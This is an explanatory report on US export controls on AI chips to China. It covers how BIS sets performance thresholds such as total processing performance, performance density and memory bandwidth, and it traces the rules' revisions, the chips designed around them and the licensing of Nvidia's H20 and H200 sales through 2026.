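# US export controls on AI chips: why the rules lag behind the technology, and whether to control inference hardware

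## What are export controls on AI chips, and what are they meant to prevent?

Export controls are government rules that require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has kept such controls in peacetime since the 1940s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial technology. Much of its work concerns "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

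In October 2022 BIS extended the controls to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make advanced chips. China was the main target. Since then, Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and its smaller rival AMD have needed licences to sell their best products there. BIS can grant these licences, so the requirement is not quite a ban, and BIS's willingness to grant them has changed a good deal since 2022.

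### What an AI chip does

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first built to draw computer graphics, and AI researchers began using it seriously around 2010 to 2012. They use it for two jobs.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company building a translation service, for example, runs a huge collection of sentences through a model and keeps adjusting the parameters until the translations are good. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model to produce output, such as when a traveller types in a line from a menu and gets a translation.

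A training run takes far more computing than one translation, but the company trains a model only occasionally, while travellers send it menus all day. For this reason, most AI computing already went to inference by early 2024, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They cited an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

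Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Anyone can copy the other three at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. A chip's performance is also easy to measure, very few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres full of them draw so much power that they are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues also caution that some specialised AI systems need little computing, so limits on large chips will not stop them, which matters for controls meant to prevent military uses.

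The rules depend on three properties of a chip. Computing speed is the number of operations it can perform each second. Memory bandwidth is how fast it moves data to and from its memory. Interconnect speed is how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains memory bandwidth by comparing the processor to a fast worker on an assembly line, whose speed is wasted if parts and instructions arrive slowly. Ordinary memory is like a warehouse across town. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked in the same package as the processor, is more like an automated warehouse at the factory. According to the guide, HBM raises bandwidth more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second to 3.35 terabytes a second. Links between chips matter because training the largest models takes thousands of chips, which must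 constantly share their partial results. The guide compares these chips to thousands of factory floors that have to stay in step.

### The law behind the controls

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows the agency to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and forbid unlicensed shipments. These powers still apply after an item has left the United States, covering both "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a foreign country.

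Congress also set limits. Under the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) for the act, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy. It should use them only as far as necessary to restrict items that would harm US security by adding significantly to another country's military potential, or to significantly further US foreign policy.

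BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first has to classify its product using the regulations' Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each type of controlled item. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, with a sub-entry for HBM, and 4A090 covers computers that contain those chips. A chip falls under 3A090 when its specifications pass certain numerical thresholds.

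The controls also depend on a chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5. It consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (and, for this purpose, Hong Kong), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules list it alongside D:5 and BIS treats it in much the same way.

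A company needs a licence for these chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery in another country. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that it regards as acting against US interests, and exporters need additional licences to supply them.

The controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. BIS covers chips made there through its *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made item comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, such as American chip-design software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is.

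Even when US export rules cover an item, the seller must check its classification, destination, use and user to determine whether the sale needs a licence. Many foreign-made items covered by the rules do not need one.

In practice, the controls reach nearly all high-end chips. According to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the 2022 rule, this is because every high-end chip in the world had some direct or indirect connection to the United States, and China had no substitutes of equal quality. BIS had already used the technique in 2020 against a single company, the Chinese telecoms and chip firm Huawei, before applying it to advanced chips for China generally. In December 2024 BIS used it again for HBM, which brought South Korean manufacturers under the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

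### The instruments

Most US agencies must publish a proposed regulation and collect public comments before issuing the final text. Congress exempted BIS from this procedure in the 2018 act. BIS has generally issued its major chip rules as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Parts of the first, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect on the day of its release, 7 October 2022, and other parts followed within two weeks. The latest took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

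The agency's main reason for acting first is to prevent stockpiling. When some companies asked for longer notice after the 2022 rule, BIS (2023) argued that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. That argument is persuasive up to a point, but BIS also conceded that it had published the 2022 rule knowing there might be unintended effects, and it made its main corrections a year later, after 43 sets of comments. Because the exemption means BIS has no legal duty to consult before it acts, the long gaps between revisions must have other causes.

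BIS can act even faster by letter. It can tell a company that a particular product now needs a licence for a particular destination, without changing the published regulations, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. In May 2025 BIS sent such letters to the makers of chip-design software about their sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

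BIS also issues guidance on how it interprets existing rules, which can have large effects without changing the regulations. In May 2025, BIS declared that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in breach of US controls, and warned that anyone using them would also be in breach. That same month, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that for those eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

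The remaining instrument is licensing policy, the standard by which officials judge applications. It can change the flow of chips without changing which chips need a licence. BIS applied a presumption of denial to China in 2022. Under this policy, officials refuse an application unless the applicant provides evidence of exceptional grounds, as officials told GAO for its report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on stated conditions, without presuming refusal. In 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for many destinations outside Group D:5.

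In January 2026 BIS moved a class of chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The class includes Nvidia's H200, a powerful data-centre chip, and anything less advanced. The notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, sets demanding conditions:

- The exporter must show that American customers will face no delays, and that the orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for the US market.
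- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, checking computing speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect and memory capacity.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips over a network.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a data centre in a third country, the presumption of denial still applied, which is odd for a rule about Chinese access to computing. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

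The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside BIS, and disputes can go through a series of committees as far as the President. An executive order requires BIS to decide within 90 days of registering an application or refer it upwards.

The law also limits the terms the US government can attach to chip exports. In August 2025 the government approved sales to China of two weaker chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and federal law forbids BIS to collect fees for considering or issuing export licences.

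### The stated aims

BIS has always put military uses first when justifying the controls. In 2023 it described the chips as critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and argued that China wanted them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS reasoned that AI trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons. GAO's auditors mention modelling nuclear explosions as one use that needs fast, efficient chips.

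BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, gives a broader account that includes coordinated cyber-espionage, cyberattacks meant to disrupt chosen targets, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It describes the danger from running advanced models as well as from training them.

The November rule uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier documents use "artificial intelligence (AI)". The term changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, but BIS explains in a footnote that its new term simply replaces "artificial intelligence".

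The controls apply to an online retailer in China as well as to a weapons laboratory, and the military aim alone does not explain why they are so wide. The official justification is that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" puts commercial technology to military use, which makes it hard for an exporter to know where a chip will end up. This argument has some merit, but BIS does sometimes distinguish between uses. Its November 2026 rule introduced a new licence requirement but exempted data centres' work on commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and posts, because such systems do not pose the same threat.

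A second aim, keeping a lead in AI, fits the breadth of the controls better. In September 2022, a month before the first rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, where it had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. BIS later told GAO's auditors that his remarks previewed the October rule.

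Officials have disagreed ever since about which aim comes first, and about whether withholding chips or selling them better protects the US lead. Those who favour sales argue that the revenue strengthens American firms and that Chinese developers who buy American chips will keep depending on them. Opponents answer that sales fill the gap in China's capabilities that the controls had opened. Separately, several former officials have objected to using the controls as leverage in trade talks. They see the 2025 deals as a break with earlier administrations' refusal to negotiate with China over national security measures.

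The wording of the rules has changed along with the argument for them. When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it too appealed to America's "technological superiority". But it said the conditions on those sales would ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, a much less demanding goal than Sullivan's.

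## How does a rule decide that a chip is too powerful to export?

BIS sets limits on figures that chip makers normally publish, chiefly computing speed, which gives exporters a test they can apply to a particular product. Anyone with a datasheet and a calculator can classify most chips in a few minutes. That helps companies comply, but it also lets designers see exactly how fast a chip can be before it needs a licence.

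### The October 2022 test

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its processing performance had to be at least 4,800. Processing performance was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions.

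Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 GB/s. It met both conditions so narrowly that BIS probably chose the limits to cover it. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both limits. BIS had reason to include link speed because slow links delay large training runs.

But a designer could take a chip outside the rule by reducing either figure, and reducing link speed was the smaller sacrifice. Nvidia made two chips for China this way, the A800 and the H800, with links of 400 GB/s. The H800 kept all of the H100's speed in AI calculations.

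In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test, explaining that it had learned of chips the 2022 rule did not cover that had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it covered. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter in the revised entry for AI chips, but the entry printed in the same document does not include it.

A lesser entry, 3A991.p, still includes a link-speed figure. It took effect on 21 October 2022, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and covers chips that perform 8 trillion operations a second or have links of 150 GB/s. It carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a licence for exports to China.

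### Total processing performance

BIS also had to repair its measure of speed. Commenters had pointed out that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed. It considered publishing a manual on how to do the calculation, then decided to rewrite the measure, which it named total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

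MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist mostly of these steps. MacTOPS is multiplied by 2 because the industry, by convention, counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed listed on the chip's datasheet.

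Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip can often perform twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 limit with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

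If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. At 64 bits, the precision that scientists use for physical simulations, it performs about 67 trillion, which would give it a TPP of only about 4,288.

The speed must also be the theoretical maximum, so a seller cannot argue that its chip runs slower in practice. And it must be the speed for "dense" calculations. Chip makers often also advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which the chip reaches by skipping some of the zeros in the data. For the H100, the sparse speed is twice the dense one, so using it by mistake would double the calculated TPP.

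### Performance density

With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could get round the rule by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose that a company cut the H100's design into four equal parts and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, safely under 4,800, and four of them would offer the same total speed as one H100. BIS added a second measure to stop this:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

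A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised type used in advanced chips since the mid-2010s, but not the memory dies. The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19.4. A version a quarter of the size would have a quarter of the TPP, so its density would still be about 19.4.

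BIS combined the two measures into two tiers:

- **Top tier (3A090.a):** TPP of 4,800 or more at any density, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **Lower tier (3A090.b):** TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800, with a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

The lower tier was for chips that a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. The 2023 rule placed looser restrictions on these chips. An exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale to China and go ahead if officials didn't object within 25 days.

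BIS also exempted some consumer products. A chip falls outside both tiers if its TPP is under 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285, so selling it to China required at least a notification. "Designed or marketed" is the only part of the test without a numerical threshold, and it depends partly on how a company advertises its product.

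A chip with a TPP of 2,400 stays outside both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Standard chip-making machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the practical limit for a single-die chip is a TPP of 2,400, not 4,800.

If a chip's TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, its designer has to keep the density below 3.2. Below 1,600 there is no density limit. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,599 each would together slightly exceed one H100, so BIS made it much less attractive to get around the rule by buying many small chips, but still possible.

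### Five chips scored

The table applies both tests to five Nvidia data-centre chips, using the company's published specifications for the versions that mount directly on server boards. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte model, with a die of about 826 square millimetres. The other four chips all have the H100's die size. The H20 and H200 appeared after the October 2022 test was no longer in force, so their results in that column are hypothetical.

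| Chip | Speed at 16 bits (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Controlled | Top tier |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled | Top tier |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not controlled | Top tier |
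| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Controlled | Top tier |

The H800 shows why BIS changed the test. In these columns, it differs from the H100 only in link speed, and that difference was enough to keep it outside the 2022 rule.

The change still left room for chips like the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the threshold for the lower tier, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier by the other route. Nvidia stayed under both thresholds by disabling much of the computing ability of an H100-sized die. The disabled silicon still counts as die area, which helps keep the density down.

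The H20 is much slower than the H100 in raw computing speed, with 85% less TPP. But because BIS had stopped testing link speed, Nvidia could give it links of 900 GB/s, more than twice as fast as the H800's. Its memory bandwidth is about a fifth higher than the H100's, which makes it much better at running models than its TPP would suggest. The H20 did not meet the published thresholds, so the government had to restrict it by letter in April 2025.

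TPP also fails to distinguish the H100 from the H200. Both chips get the same score because they have the same computing speed, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

### Measures of memory

BIS began to measure memory in December 2024, but only as a component. China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow their production. In BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the new entry 3A090.c covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

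**Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the memory package or stack in square millimetres**

A stack that moves 800 GB/s and occupies 110 square millimetres, for example, has a density of about 7.3. BIS chose a density for much the same reason as with processors. If the limit applied to bandwidth alone, a chip maker could get around it by using more, smaller HBM stacks at little extra cost. All the HBM then in production exceeded the limit of 2, so the limit separates HBM from ordinary memory but does not distinguish better HBM from worse.

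The HBM control, 3A090.c, no longer applies once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a chip whose main function is processing. The chip's TPP and performance density then determine whether it needs a licence, which is why the H20 could carry so much HBM and remain outside the thresholds.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the rules for finished chips. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review for China if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is less than 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the standard type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it.

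**Total DRAM bandwidth = the combined bandwidth, in GB/s, between the processor and all its DRAM chips**

The memory bandwidth total covers memory inside the processor's package, such as HBM, and memory outside it, such as the type used on graphics cards. Bandwidth to more distant memory may count as "interconnect bandwidth" instead, but it must count toward one total or the other, so a company can't leave bandwidth out by moving memory elsewhere in a system. BIS set no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but applicants must report it.

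Unlike the earlier limits, these determine whether a licence application can avoid the presumption of denial. A chip below them still needs a licence if it falls under 3A090, and its exporter must meet the other conditions to avoid the presumption. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, has a TPP of about 20,918 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so the TPP limit appears to have been set with that chip in mind. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

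BIS also tried to stop companies from designing new chips to fall just under the limit, as Nvidia had done with the H20. The easier review applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and an exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

### Counting a whole data centre

All of these limits apply to individual chips or memory packages. In November 2026 BIS applied TPP to a whole data centre, the first time it had done so in a rule it intended to enforce. The rule, which covers remote access, requires exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster note that the total can include several linked sites, and advise companies to comment on both the threshold and how the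 total is calculated.

When applying for a licence, exporters must add together the TPP of every chip, according to the copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so by that method a data centre would cross the threshold of 12,000,000 with its 758th H100. At full power, those chips would draw a little over half a megawatt, before cooling and other equipment.

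It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia sells its GB200 Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and each chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so a full rack has a TPP of about 2,880,000. The threshold equals slightly more than four racks, so an operator that devoted five to Chinese customers would exceed it.

BIS describes the regulated volume of computing power as "significant". Four racks are a small installation for companies that train the largest models, but they could run a capable model for many users. The threshold is therefore low if BIS is mainly concerned about training, but easier to justify if it is also concerned about inference.

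### What the numbers leave out

TPP measures what a chip could do in theory, but what it does in practice depends heavily on software. If engineers improve a program so that it keeps a chip busy half the time instead of a quarter, they double the useful work without changing the chip's TPP.

The formula also doesn't account for gains from lower precision. It multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operations, which makes chips easier to compare. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so both speeds give a TPP of 15,832. But a developer who finds a way to train or run a model at 8 bits instead of 16 without losing quality can get up to twice as much work from the same hardware.

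A larger omission is the number of chips a buyer has. BIS told a commenter in 2023 that entries 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip. A buyer can therefore collect any number of chips that fall below the thresholds, which make computing more expensive for that buyer but don't cap the total. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100 and more than eight times its memory bandwidth. They are not a perfect substitute, because they cost more to buy, house and power, and dividing the work among them takes effort.

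BIS has started to limit quantity in its 2026 rules, for example through the data-centre threshold and the cap on H200-class sales to China, which the regulation counts in aggregate TPP from the date a chip model went on sale. Neither accounts for how long the chips run. A data centre that stays just under 12,000,000 TPP for two years can do as much computing as one twice its size does in a year.

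Nobody can tell from a chip's specifications what a buyer will do with it, either. The same H200 can run product recommendations or help design a missile. For the January 2026 licences, BIS relies on the exporter's statements that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not, without permission, give undisclosed users the parameters of models trained on the chips.

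BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate. This is much harder than measuring bandwidth, because a laboratory can test a sample of chips before they leave the United States, but the use BIS needs to check begins only after they arrive.

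## How often have the rules been revised, and what was sold in between?

Two of the gaps between revisions since October 2022 were a little over a year long, close to the estimate of about a year that people who follow the controls often give. After December 2024 the changes came much faster, and several undid earlier ones.

The table lists the main steps up to December 2026. Each gap runs from one announcement to the next, because companies start to react when they learn of a change, which may be weeks before it takes effect.

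| Announced | Step | In force | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on AI chips | By 21 October 2022 | – |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds, without link speed | 17 November 2023 (23 October for Nvidia's data-centre chips) | 12 months |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | 31 December 2024 for HBM | 13½ months |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Main parts never enforced | 6 weeks |
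| 9 April 2025 | Letter requiring licences for the H20 | At once | 3 months |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule | At once | 5 weeks |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that H20 licences will follow | First licences in August 2025 | 2 months |
| 13 January 2026 | Easier licensing for the H200 | 15 January 2026 | 6 months |
| 15 November 2026 | Controls on remote access | 19 November 2026 | 10 months |

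BIS also issued smaller rules, including corrections in April 2024 and a January 2025 rule on checks by the factories that make other companies' chips.

### The A800 and H800

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first rule, the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences to ship the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. The October rule used the same two measures, so Nvidia's engineers had a head start on designing around it.

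By early November 2022 Nvidia had confirmed that the A800, with its slower links, was in production. The H800 followed by March 2023.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth roughly $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Nvidia has not published how many A800s and H800s it delivered.

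The October 2023 rule gave exporters a month before it took effect. Six days after announcing it, the government told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to its data-centre chips. That left almost no time for a last rush of shipments, and the orders for 2024 now needed a licence.

In the same revision, BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, to deal with purchases made through other countries. CSIS also notes evidence of significant stockpiling in China during the rule's first year.

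### The H20, and the memory that BIS had left alone

Nvidia's next workaround, the H20, took even less time. In early November 2023, less than a month after the new thresholds came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the chip's specifications. Weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia about redesigning chips to fit under the limits. If a redesigned chip enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

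She left office in January 2025 with the H20 still on sale. SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million of them over the following months. At the reported price of $12,000 to $13,000 each, a million would have brought in $12 billion to $13 billion.

BIS moved to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the 2022 and 2023 rules had restricted advanced processors but had not imposed a China-wide restriction on the HBM used with them. Huawei could therefore design its own AI chips and fit them with foreign memory, mostly from Samsung.

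On 2 December 2024 BIS required licences, with a presumption of denial, for supplying advanced HBM to China or to any company headquartered there, wherever it took delivery. BIS let suppliers keep selling HBM2, an older type introduced in 2016, but only directly to end users who would not use it for AI. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and widened the controls on chip-making equipment.

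AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that the government signalled HBM controls for about nine months before announcing them, and that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. The HBM restrictions took effect about four weeks after the announcement. In those weeks, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million more stacks, probably worth over $1 billion.

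According to AI Frontiers, the 13 million stacks that the US let through while announcing a ban would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each. This estimate assumes that nearly every stack ends up in a working chip.

SemiAnalysis later forecast that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to about 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If both estimates are roughly right, the stockpile postponed the shortage by about a year.

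Some HBM also got through after the deadline. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory loosely to very simple processors. That took the memory outside the 2024 controls, and a buyer in China could detach and reuse it. The companies' revenues have since returned to normal, so SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

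The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious chip rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier rules had focused on China and places from which chips might reach it. The new rule required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and divided the world into three groups.

Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, and arms-embargoed countries such as China remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries each had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Some companies could qualify for more, and small orders did not count toward the allowance. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced models, unless their developers had already published them.

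Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, so the country allowances never took effect.

The Trump administration promised a replacement, but the old rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026. That month, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

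Dropping the rule took four months and reflected a change of government. Formally replacing it took another eighteen months, and only that delay looks like an agency falling behind.

### The H20, stopped and released

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The October 2023 thresholds had left out these specifications.

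Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the letter arrived. The company could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. AMD warned that similar restrictions on its MI308 could cost it up to $800 million.

Three months later the policy changed again. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it of licences to sell the chip restricted in April. BIS began issuing them in August, alongside the arrangement for the government to take 15% of the proceeds.

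Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the ban was imposed.

### The H200 rule

The H200 had exceeded the thresholds since its launch, so Nvidia could not sell it to China without a licence that officials would normally refuse. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, Trump had met President Xi earlier in 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the change for months.

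BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Officials would now judge case by case applications to export chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, provided that exporters protected American supply, had samples tested and ruled out military uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added requirements that applicants list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and describe the buyer's physical security. Applications are again presumed denied if the applicant does not provide the required certification or commit to providing it before export.

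The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the 25% through an import tariff. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes how the tariff works with a testing rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must be tested in the United States, so they have to enter the country first. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on these imports, which in effect taxes their export to China.

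CNAS also turned the rule's cap, 50% of each product's US shipments, into a number of chips:

- Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025.
- About 85% of them went to customers in the United States, or 1.7 million.
- Half of that is 850,000.
- Adding AMD's MI325X on the same basis brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

The 85% comes from estimates of where the world's AI computing power is located, since Nvidia does not publish H200 sales by country. CNAS expected the cap to stay about the same because American buyers had mostly switched to newer chips. If the government licensed every type of chip the rule allows, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million H200 equivalents.

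Almost 900,000 chips would be more than twice the 390,000 H200 equivalents CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. CNAS says its estimate is very uncertain, and that factories could make far more if China solved its HBM shortage. Even so, the cap looks generous for a rule meant to protect an American lead.

CNAS also doubted that any exporter could honestly meet the supply condition. The H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its advanced capacity was about three times what it could supply, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, had sold its entire output for 2026.

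### Licences for hundreds of thousands, deliveries of far fewer

Officials approved sales quickly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

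Those approvals covered 21 applications and were granted by 11 May 2026, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*. The companies had asked to send nearly 949,000 chips to Alibaba and its affiliates, and 150,000 to Tencent and its affiliates.

The total approved is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. That may be a coincidence, because the published totals do not separate the H200 from other models. But BIS approved this volume within four months of the rule taking effect. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

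Beijing was now the main obstacle to H200 sales. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". China published no formal ban. By mid-July more Chinese buyers had American licences, but Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

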